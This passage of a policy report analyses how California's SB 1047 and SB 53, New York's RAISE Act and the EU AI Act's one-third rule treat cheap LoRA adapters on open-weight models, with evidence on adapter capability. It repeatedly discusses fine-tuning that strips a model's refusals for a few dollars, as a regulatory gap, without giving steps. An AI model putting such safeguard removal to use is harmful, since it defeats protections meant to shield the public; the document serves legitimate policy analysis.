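Mozilla, Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI wrote to Wiener in August that responsibility should depend on each party's ability to cause or reduce harm (Mozilla, 2024). According to a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, original developers would stop releasing the open models that smaller companies depend on if they were liable for other people's misuse.

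Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* argued that Meta trains its Llama models to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or bombs, but probably can't stop people who download them from removing the refusals through fine-tuning. If a developer's duties cover derivatives of its model, the only way to comply might therefore be to withhold the weights. Some of the bill's supporters thought it should have that effect.

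Several of these objections were to earlier drafts, and the August amendments partly met them. The amendments required developers to take reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. The final text also covered only harms that the developer's own creation, storage, use or release of a model caused or materially enabled. thezvi argued that a careless developer whose model caused a catastrophe would probably lose a lawsuit under existing law anyway.

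These changes would have protected developers from liability for misuse that nobody could have expected, but much less from liability for the removal of safeguards, which any competent developer expects. If someone can train away Base C's refusals for $40, its developer has to base the release decision on what the model could do without them. Under the bill, a developer could have released a model of modest ability, but probably not one that could help someone kill thousands of people, which seems a reasonable result for a bill about catastrophes. The stronger part of the objection is about uncertainty, since the developer would have had to judge before release what strangers could get its model to do with up to $10 million of further training.

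Newsom made a different criticism in the Office of the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He argued that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be equally or more dangerous. An adapter that made Base A dangerous would be an example. SB 53 does not solve this problem. It uses the same 10^26 figure, and the Legislature concedes in the law's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risk in the future and need further legislation.

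### SB 53: who counts as a frontier developer

SB 53, as published in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines the model and the person separately.

Subdivision (i) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding model. Subdivision (h) defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" at least that much compute to train it.

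If a student downloads Base C and trains the adapter, the adapted model is a frontier model, since its cumulative compute is about twice the threshold. The student has arguably trained a frontier model, because the statute treats fine-tuning as part of training. But the student has used only 4×10^19 operations, and the threshold is 2.5 million times higher. On the plain reading, the student is not a frontier developer and has no obligations under SB 53, whether the adapter trains the model to write recipes or to stop refusing dangerous requests.

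A legislative analysis written for the final hearings supports this result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes a frontier developer as someone who trains or plans to train a frontier model and "has access to the level of compute required", which the student does not. This paraphrase is looser than the statute, though, because subdivision (h) depends on the compute a company has used or intends to use. A cloud company with an enormous data center has access to 10^26 operations even if it only ever trains an adapter on Base C.

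Subdivision (h) could also be read more broadly. It measures the person's compute against "the technical specifications found in subdivision (i)", which include the original training run. Someone could argue that a student who builds on Base C has "used" the 2×10^26 operations that went into training it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a think tank overview, could suggest the wider reading, because it describes compute as cumulative and frontier developers simply as entities that trained such models. But it is weak support, because it omits the condition about the person's own compute and doesn't discuss people who modify someone else's model. The wider reading would also make everyone who fine-tunes Base C a frontier developer, although the legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It would also make the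 words "the person has used" almost redundant.

Under the plain reading, a larger modification can produce a frontier model that has no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 6×10^25 operations and publishes it, and a second company continues the training with another 6×10^25. The combined 1.2×10^26 operations make the result a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer. A single company that did both runs would be a frontier developer. The cumulative count therefore mainly prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting its own training into stages, which was a possible loophole in the federal reporting rule proposed in 2024. It does little about successive modifications by separate companies.

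### Revenue and "substantially modified" versions

SB 53 has a second tier for "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had added that test to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

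The revenue test applies only to frontier developers, which it divides into two tiers. A corporation with billions in revenue that trains only adapters falls into neither tier. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use. The civil penalties, up to $1 million per violation, also apply only to them.

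Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Deploying includes making a model available for others to modify, so publishing its weights counts as deployment. The basic report contains little more than a contact address, the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and the results.

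The statute doesn't define "substantially modified". A large frontier developer has to explain in its framework how it decides what counts, so two companies could treat the same change differently. An adapter that removed Base C's refusals would probably count under any ordinary meaning of the words, even though it would add less than a millionth to Base C's compute.

Base C's own developer would probably owe a new report if it released that adapted version, but nobody would owe one if the student released the identical file. A company that is already a frontier developer because of another model would arguably owe a report if it fine-tuned Base C and released the result, because the provision refers to "an existing frontier model", not to the company's own.

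SB 53 drops SB 1047's express duty to test derivatives and leaves the original developer with a more indirect duty. The developer's framework must address catastrophic risks from its models. These include a foreseeable risk that deployment will materially contribute, through certain kinds of incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. A developer that publishes weights would struggle to argue that it could not foresee someone removing the model's refusals.

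Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents involving their models within 15 days. These include unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury. Whether a downloader's fine-tuning is "unauthorized" presumably depends on the license. Even when the rule applies, reporting a death afterward is a much weaker control than testing the model before release.

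California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General change the scope by regulation. The committee expected that the department might recommend criteria based on capabilities, since more efficient training could lower the compute needed for a dangerous model.

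That would help with Base A and a powerful adapter, but it fits poorly with other instructions in the same section. The department must favor definitions that are simple, can be applied before training begins, and can be verified by outsiders. A capability test can't be applied before training because it needs a finished model. Measuring the compute used by one person largely satisfies the first two requirements.

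### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 covered only "large developers", which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as those spending at least $100 million on compute, so it would not cover someone who spends only $40 on an adapter. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

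The same version limited liability to harm that was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and in which the developer's conduct was a "substantial factor". A company that published weights could have used both conditions to argue that the person who removed the safeguards was responsible, rather than the company.

That version also had a separate rule for distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the compute for distillation cost more than $5 million. Fine-tuning data often consists of a stronger model's answers, so an adapter on Base A could in principle have qualified under this rule, but the 10-million-token run would have cost only about $3. SB 53's definition of a frontier model has no distillation rule.

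New York's governor can negotiate substantial changes to a bill when signing it, and the state amended the RAISE Act this way. The act's 2025 text is therefore not a reliable guide to the law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with its own law, SB 315, in July 2026.

California's result may not hold in New York or Illinois. A statute that copies subdivisions (h) and (i) would also treat the adapter on Base C as a covered model held by an uncovered person. A clause on distilled or modified models could reach further if its cost floor were low enough and its duties were not limited to companies with $500 million in revenue or $100 million in compute spending.

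## The EU AI Act and its one-third rule for modified models

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose AI models since August 2025. Its safety duties begin at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American and Californian figure, so Base B falls under them and Base A does not. Under a separate European Commission test, people who modify someone else's model normally take on duties of their own only if they use more than a third of the compute that trained the original. California's SB 53 instead compares a person's compute with a fixed number. Training an adapter on 10 million tokens uses far less compute than either threshold.

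### Three figures and their origins

The Act places its duties for models on the "provider", the person or company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, has documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. These include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

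Three figures help to sort models into these groups:

- One billion parameters. Recital 98, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes models of at least this size as general-purpose if their training used a large amount of data.
- 10^23 FLOP. The Commission uses this figure as an indicator that a model is general-purpose, provided that the model generates language, or makes images or video from text.
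- 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model with more training compute than this presumptively has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk.

The 10^23 figure comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which aren't binding but explain how the Commission will enforce the Act. Recital 98 doesn't define "a large amount of data", so the Commission combined parameters and data into one compute figure. The guidelines' annex covers eight models with 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters, whose training took between 7.5×10^22 and 6.5×10^23 FLOP.

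The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had proposed 10^22 in an April 2025 draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The Commission raised the figure to 10^23 after deciding that some of its earlier examples, which academic groups and non-profits had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative. By the 6ND rule, a model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 after about 17 trillion tokens, more than 800 times the number given by Chinchilla's ratio. The figure therefore reflects the current habit of overtraining small models and could become out of date if that habit changes.

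The 10^25 figure is set in the Act itself, and the guidelines don't derive it. It seems to have been close to the frontier when legislators agreed on it. Heim and Koessler found that by July 2024 one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, had officially exceeded it, while outside estimates put a few others above it, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

Under Recital 111, the 10^25 count is cumulative and covers the computation for all activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) proposes a 15% line for fine-tuning and concludes that fine-tuning compute likely counts toward the European threshold. Even with the adapter's compute included, Base A stays well below that threshold.

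### How many models the thresholds capture

Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might exceed it, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate of about 30 publicly available models above the higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP in April 2025. In the same month, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) put the number of companies behind such models at 11.

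Kumar and Manning projected the world's total training compute and divided it among models of different sizes, based on how it was divided from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would capture a steadier number of new models, 14 to 16 a year.

The number of regulated models may differ from these counts because some of the models will never be available in the EU and the Commission can change the threshold. Kumar and Manning also leave out companies that become providers by modifying someone else's model, so the total depends partly on how the Commission treats modifications. If every adapted copy of Base B counted as a new systemic-risk model, even the top of their range would probably be much too low.

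### The original developer and everyone else

The guidelines treat an adapter differently depending on who trains it. A model's "lifecycle" begins with its large pre-training run, and anything its provider does to it afterward, even after release, counts as part of the same model. If Base A's own developer trains the 10-million-token adapter, it has updated Base A. The developer must keep the model's documentation current and monitor whether its cumulative training compute reaches the systemic-risk threshold.

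Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the person doing it becomes a provider. Section 3.2 of the European Commission's guidelines addresses this for "downstream modifiers", who are separate from the original provider and don't act on its behalf. They become providers if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

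Who controls the weights can help determine whose modification it is. When a customer fine-tunes a closed model through a company's online service, the company still holds the weights, which is a reason to treat the modification as the company's. Someone who downloads Base A fully controls their copy, so any modification they make to it is plainly theirs.

A modifier who exceeds the one-third threshold is a provider only if they place the modified model on the market. Uploading it to a public repository or giving it away can count, but the Act's definition requires the supply to be "in the course of a commercial activity". A student who posts an adapter purely as a hobby may therefore be outside the rules, however much compute they used.

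### The test applied to Base A and Base B

An adapter on Base A reaches the one-third line when its compute, 4ND', equals a third of the original 6ND, where D' is the number of fine-tuning tokens:

4ND' = 2ND, so D' = D/2

To reach the one-third threshold, someone training an adapter would need half as many tokens as the original developer used in pre-training, compared with a third for full fine-tuning, whatever the size of the model.

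When the modifier can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines set a fallback threshold of a third of 10^23 FLOP for a model without systemic risk and a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. The table gives both versions of the test (all figures are calculated).

| | Base A | Base B |
|---|---|---|
| Original training compute | 6.3×10^24 FLOP | 3.8×10^25 FLOP |
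| One-third line | 2.1×10^24 FLOP | 1.3×10^25 FLOP |
| Adapter tokens needed to reach it | 7.5 trillion | 7.8 trillion |
| Factor by which the 10-million-token run falls short | 750,000 | 780,000 |
| Fallback line | 3.3×10^22 FLOP | 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Adapter tokens needed to reach the fallback | 119 billion | 2.1 trillion |
| Factor by which the 10-million-token run falls short | 12,000 | 206,000 |

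Reaching the one-third threshold would cost about $2.1 million for Base A and $13 million for Base B, at the price used earlier for SB 1047 ($1 per 10^18 operations). The 10-million-token runs for the same models cost about $3 and $16.

The fallback is stricter than the main test for both models, and 63 times stricter for Base A. A company planning a very large modification therefore has good reason to find out how much compute the original model took to train. This shouldn't be hard if the developer has published the number of parameters and training tokens, since the guidelines accept estimates within 30%.

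The relative test also sets a higher threshold for modifying larger models. Base B's threshold of 1.3×10^25 is above the 10^25 of training compute at which a model is presumed to have systemic risk. A company could therefore use as much compute to modify Base B as it would need to train such a model from scratch, and still not meet the criterion.

The guidelines don't specify whether several modifications by the same company add up. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick recommends keeping a running total in case they do. This would hardly matter for ordinary adapters, because a company would have to repeat the run on Base A 750,000 times to reach the one-third threshold.

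### Sampling, synthetic data and distillation

Models often generate the data used for fine-tuning, so the compute behind an adapter can exceed 4ND'. The annex to the guidelines gives two definitions of training compute, and which one applies depends on the model.

For a model without systemic risk, such as Base A, a modifier counts the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". That would include the forward and backward passes through the frozen weights, but arguably not the compute used to generate the training examples.

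The definition is wider for Base B. The modifier would also count the forward passes that generate synthetic data, including discarded data, unless the data is publicly accessible. In the European Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100.

If a modifier used Base B itself to produce training data in this way, each token in the final training set would take 20N operations to generate and 4N to train on. Ten million such tokens would take 9.7×10^19 FLOP, which is six times the compute of the plain adapter run but only about 1/130,000 of the one-third line. In reinforcement learning, the 2N operations for generating each token would presumably count as well.

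Both counts omit some of the compute behind a good adapter. The annex leaves out the compute behind the "parent" model in distillation, behind reward models (which score answers during reinforcement learning), and behind what people learn from failed experiments. An adapter that teaches Base A to imitate a much stronger model therefore benefits from that model's training without adding it to the total. Counting all of the parent's compute would be a poor remedy, because a few thousand of its answers transfer only part of its capabilities.

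### What a modifier above the line would owe

If training Base A on the 7.5 trillion tokens made someone a provider, they would mainly have to document the modification for regulators and for companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Recital 109 limits these duties to the modification and its data. A provider outside the EU would also need an authorized representative there.

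An open-source release would reduce the modifier's duties further, to the copyright policy and data summary, if the license and publication meet the Act's conditions and the model has no systemic risk. None of these duties requires the modifier to test whether Base A has become dangerous. The Act would require that testing only if the modified model had systemic-risk status, which under the compute criterion means cumulative training compute above 10^25 FLOP.

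A modifier who crossed the one-third threshold for Base B would have much heavier duties, because the modified model would be presumed to have systemic risk too. They would have to notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft (as far as that still makes sense for published weights). These duties would matter for someone who removes the model's refusals, but reaching the threshold would take the compute of 780,000 such runs.

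### What the draft would have covered

The April draft also used one-third, but as a fraction of the fixed thresholds. A modifier would have taken on the general duties by using more than roughly 3×10^21 FLOP, and the systemic-risk duties by using more than roughly 3×10^24 FLOP if the original model already had systemic risk. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the two texts, describes the threshold as unchanged, but the difference is large.

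| Duties and model | Draft line | Adapter tokens | Final line | Adapter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General duties, Base A | 3×10^21 | 11 billion | 2.1×10^24 | 7.5 trillion |
| General duties, Base B | 3×10^21 | 1.9 billion | 1.3×10^25 | 7.8 trillion |
| Systemic-risk duties, Base B | 3×10^24 | 1.9 trillion | 1.3×10^25 | 7.8 trillion |

The final text raised the draft's threshold for the general duties by a factor of 700 for Base A and about 4,200 for Base B. A well-funded company could plausibly fine-tune on 2 to 11 billion tokens, so the draft might have classed some serious commercial modifiers as providers. The 10-million-token run would still have fallen below the draft's threshold, by a factor of about 1,100 on Base A and 185 on Base B.

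Under the draft, someone who modified a model without systemic risk would also have owed the systemic-risk duties if the compute for the original model and the modification together exceeded 10^25 and they knew, or should have known, the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that the original provider would never have had to assess such a model for systemic risk, so the modifier had to do it.

Section 3.2 of the final guidelines lacks this condition, which leaves a gap for models trained with between 7.5×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. Suppose a company takes a model trained with 9×10^24 FLOP and adds 2×10^24. The total of 1.1×10^25 is above the systemic-risk threshold, but the modification is only 22% of the original compute. Article 51 would presume that the modified model has high-impact capabilities, but under the one-third criterion the modifier wouldn't be its provider. SB 53 similarly allows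 a frontier model to have no frontier developer. An ordinary adapter could push a model over the EU threshold only if the base model's training compute were already within about a millionth of it.

### Routes that do not depend on compute

Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, a model below the threshold of 10^23 FLOP is still a general-purpose model if, exceptionally, it shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. One model in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and used 7.5×10^22 FLOP, just under the threshold. If an adapter somehow gave it much broader abilities, whoever placed the result on the market could become a provider, even though the fine-tuning run added only 1.5×10^17 FLOP.

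This exception seems poorly suited to the adapters that cause most concern, because a modifier who wants a model to be good at hacking improves it at one kind of task without making it more general. The exception also adds nothing for Base A, which is already a general-purpose model, and it again triggers the duties on documentation and copyright.

Designation is potentially much more useful. The Commission, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, can designate a model as having systemic risk if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to the high-impact level. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include benchmark results and numbers of users as well as compute. Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* notes that designation can apply to a model below the compute threshold. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according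 to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

The Commission could therefore designate an adapted copy of Base A even if its compute were below 10^25 FLOP. It would need to address the decision to a provider, and the modifier would be far below the one-third threshold for becoming one. But that threshold is only an indicator. The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities, and an adapter that raised Base A to the high-impact level would surely do so. However, designation takes effect when the provider learns of the decision, and by then other people may have downloaded the adapted weights.

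The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects this level to rise over time. An adapter might make Base A as dangerous as the leading model of 2024 without bringing it close to the leading models of 2026. The designation route could then fail to cover Base A despite the danger, because it depends on how a model compares with others. Base B's developer could also argue that the level has risen enough that its model is no longer among the most advanced, though the Commission would weigh how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

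The Commission will reject a provider's argument that its model presents no systemic risk because it refuses dangerous requests. Safeguards count only toward the duty to reduce the risk, so removing Base B's refusals doesn't change its class, just as it didn't under Executive Order 14110.

It is less clear whether removing safeguards makes the modifier a provider. Someone could argue that an adapter which trains away Base B's refusals significantly changes systemic risk, however little compute it takes. The guidelines' wording allows this argument because it calls for case-by-case assessment. But the Commission regards a model with effective safeguards as still posing systemic risk, which suggests that the risk lies in the model's underlying capabilities. The Stack, however, reports that the guidelines cover modifiers *only* if they use more than a third of the original resources. A student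 looking at the published figures would reasonably conclude that they have no obligations.

### Reasons for the high line, and the critics' reply

The Commission starts from the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. The Commission thinks most fine-tuning doesn't change a model that much, but a modification that uses a third of the original compute probably does. Such a modification will probably also involve enough new data to justify the copyright and transparency duties.

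It chose a relative figure because a given amount of training data takes more compute on a larger model. People who modify large models would therefore reach a fixed threshold with less data than people who modify small ones. In the table for the draft, Base B reaches the threshold after 1.9 billion tokens and Base A after 11 billion.

On systemic risk, the European Commission holds that the original provider can't reasonably anticipate how a very large modification will change its model's risks, so the modifier has to assess them. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". In the draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification yet changed systemic risk significantly, but the final section on modifiers does not repeat that assumption.

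*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares possible criteria and sets out the main objection to a compute threshold. Such a threshold would miss modifications that use little compute but still increase risk, such as a small amount of fine-tuning to remove safeguards. Developers could also stay just below the threshold or restructure their training to use less compute. Thresholds based on the amount of fine-tuning data have the same weaknesses. The size of the modifier's business is easy to measure but a poor guide to risk.

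The objection about low-compute modifications seems clearly right for safeguards. The Commission's claim that more compute brings more change may be a fair generalization about what a model knows, but training a model to stop refusing is a different kind of change, and the compute it takes has little to do with the compute used in pre-training. The point about gaming the threshold matters less here, because an ordinary adapter uses hundreds of thousands of times less compute than the threshold, so nobody needs to hold it just below.

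A rule could instead depend on the kind of modification. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal by Hacker and Holweg that separates insubstantial modifications, such as system prompts and minor fine-tuning, from substantial ones. Substantial modifications include reinforcement learning with human or AI feedback and "jailbreaking and related interventions". An adapter that removed Base B's refusals would presumably count as substantial regardless of the compute used to train it.

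This would cover the case that the one-third rule misses, but companies also use reinforcement learning for many harmless purposes, and people would dispute where minor fine-tuning ends and substantial fine-tuning begins. If a substantial change also brought the full systemic-risk duties, someone who had spent $16 on an adapter would have to evaluate a 405-billion-parameter model and report to the Commission. Few such people could do this, and those with bad intentions wouldn't try. A simple ban on publishing versions with the safeguards removed might be easier to follow, but would still be hard to enforce against anonymous uploaders.

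### What stays with the original provider

Orrick reads the guidelines as implicitly leaving responsibility with the original provider when a modification falls below the one-third threshold, even though the provider didn't make the change. The firm sees a possible exception where the modifier markets the model under its own name. It also points out that modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider about their changes, so the provider may not have the information it needs to update its documents.

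Orrick suggests contracts that require modifiers to report changes and allow audits. An open-weight provider that adds such terms could lose its exemption from the documentation duties, because an open-source license has to let people modify the model freely. The guidelines do allow proportionate terms that restrict dangerous uses. Base B's developer has no exemption to lose, since systemic-risk models don't qualify for it, but a contract is of little use against someone who downloads the weights and can't be traced.

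The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary way for providers to show compliance, addresses modification mainly through commitments by the original provider. Signatories promise to update their documentation when a model changes. Under the safety and security chapter, signatories with systemic-risk models also commit to safeguards that can withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they distribute the model. A provider that publishes weights therefore has to consider in advance which safeguards a small adapter could undo.

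This fits the Commission's reasoning about foreseeability. If a provider can anticipate all but very large modifications, it should anticipate a $16 adapter that removes refusals. Base B's provider therefore has to consider the adapter, although the person who trains it does not. For Base A, nobody has to, because neither the provider nor the modifier has systemic-risk duties.

Meta, whose models supplied the sizes for Base A and Base B, has not signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, so it must meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, including about modifications over a model's lifecycle. Models on the market before August 2, 2025, including the 2024 models on which the two examples are based,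 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as August 29, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set of requests concerned safety, security and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These efforts target companies that develop models, as one would expect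 if almost no modifier qualifies as a provider.

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of amendments, delayed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. The changes that Help Net Security describes don't alter the compute thresholds, but one of them may affect people who train adapters. From December 2, 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people who haven't consented. The ban depends on what a system produces, so an adapter's small size doesn't exempt someone who offers a service built on it. It is less clear whether the ban covers an adapter file on its own, because the Act distinguishes models from systems, which have further components such as a user interface.

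People who publish modified models rarely mention the Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched more than four million description pages on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and found relevant references on 1,394 of them, or 0.033%. One page described its model as a fine-tuned LoRA provided under the Act's framework. The low number is weak evidence of noncompliance, because the one-third threshold is so high that most publishers who don't mention the Act may have no provider duties.

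Another owner claimed that a model wasn't general-purpose because its training compute was below the Act's supposed threshold of 10^23 FLOP. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that this figure comes from the non-binding guidelines and that the Act's definition has no compute threshold. Using a model that falls outside the definition can still create duties, for example when someone builds it into a chatbot that has to identify itself as AI.

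## How much capability an adapter can add

Training an adapter on 10 million tokens takes far less compute than any of the thresholds above, but adapters can still add a good deal of capability. On datasets of the size that developers usually use after pre-training, a well-configured adapter does about as well as full fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, even a rank-1 adapter can match full fine-tuning. Adapters do worse than full fine-tuning when the training data is a large body of new material, such as 20 billion tokens of code.

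### Matching full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab tested this in the article that also gives the two-thirds figure for an adapter's compute. John Schulman and colleagues fine-tuned models from Meta's Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, both with adapters of ranks from 1 to 512 and with full fine-tuning. They used two public datasets, Tulu3 for instruction following and OpenThoughts3 for reasoning. For every rank, they tried a range of learning rates (the size of each training step) and compared the best results, because a badly chosen rate can make a good method look poor.

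High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve for a while and then fell behind, and the higher the rank, the later this happened. They kept learning after that, but learned less from each further example. The curves show loss on the training text, which changes smoothly but is less direct evidence of ability than a test score.

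The results depended on how the team set up the adapters:

- Adapters worked much better on the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's parameters, than on the attention matrices alone, where Hu and colleagues had originally recommended putting them. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 0.24 billion trained parameters in the feed-forward matrices beat 0.25 billion in the attention matrices.
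- The best learning rate for an adapter was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning, a pattern that held across 14 models.
- Adapters lost more than full fine-tuning when each training step covered a large batch of examples, and a higher rank didn't help. Both methods did best with small batches, so this costs a modifier little.

Someone who reused the learning rate from full fine-tuning, or trained only the attention matrices, would therefore underestimate what adapters can do.

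Smaller experiments have found similar results. mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* repeated the experiments on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and found that adapters matched full fine-tuning when data was limited, again with a learning rate about ten times higher. Baseten (2025), which sells AI infrastructure, trained adapters to write clinical notes. Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 began to fall behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, while those of rank 8 and above still matched it.

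### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

Thinking Machines Lab used reinforcement learning to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (grade-school level) and the harder MATH. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely. A rank-1 adapter reached the same peak score as full fine-tuning, within experimental noise. The team used Llama because Qwen's developers had included data in pre-training to improve their models' mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning adds.

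A larger experiment used an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and DeepMath, a bigger and harder set of math problems. The model improved almost identically with adapters of different ranks and with full fine-tuning, including on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition, that were not in the training data. With both methods, the model began writing longer solutions, checking its work and abandoning approaches that failed.

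The explanation is that this kind of training supplies very little information. Each attempt, or episode, changes the model by

G = S × Adv

where S is a direction that depends only on the model and the text it wrote. Adv, the advantage, is a single number for how much better the attempt did than average. Only Adv depends on R, the rule that decides which answers earn a reward. The information that the update carries about R therefore can't exceed the information in Adv:

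I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂(number of values Adv can take)

If Adv has two possible values, one for success and one for failure, each episode supplies one bit of information, however long the answer. In supervised training, every token of a worked example carries some information, so an example of several thousand tokens can supply roughly a thousand times as much.

The MATH experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten for every bit, so it has more than enough capacity to store the information the training supplies.

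This bound limits how much the model learns about the reward, not how much its behavior or test scores change. A few bits could switch a model from guessing quickly to working carefully, if it can already do both. The bound applies to policy-gradient methods, the family used here, but an algorithm that also trained the model to predict its surroundings could learn far more per episode.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters than a rank-1 adapter has. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K after reinforcement learning that changed only 13 parameters, or 26 bytes. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well, which fits the argument about information. Twenty-six bytes is too little to store the arithmetic needed for the test, so the model must already have had nearly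 all of this ability.

By contrast, *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports that very small adapters, which train only a few vectors, lack the flexibility to improve a model's reasoning. How small an adapter can be and still work probably depends on how its parameters connect to the rest of the model. The paper also found that standard LoRA did worse than variants such as DoRA, which trains the size and direction of weights separately. DoRA beat full fine-tuning with an average score of 46.6%. Standard LoRA's weaker result hardly helps a regulator, because DoRA is also a low-rank adapter.

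The survey *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) also describes adapters as surprisingly competitive in reinforcement learning. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) makes the weaker claim that they match full fine-tuning "in certain cases" and describes their behavior in reinforcement learning as less well understood than in supervised training.

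### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained

DeepSeek-R1-Zero probably made the largest gain from this kind of training of any published model of known cost. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the base version of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active), by reinforcement learning alone. The company rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking its most common answer over many attempts at each question raised the score to 86.7%. OpenAI's o1, then a leading closed reasoning model, scored 79.2%.

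The gains were uneven. The table compares R1-Zero with the standard DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model but had ordinary instruction training.

| Test | Subject | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2 | 77.9 |
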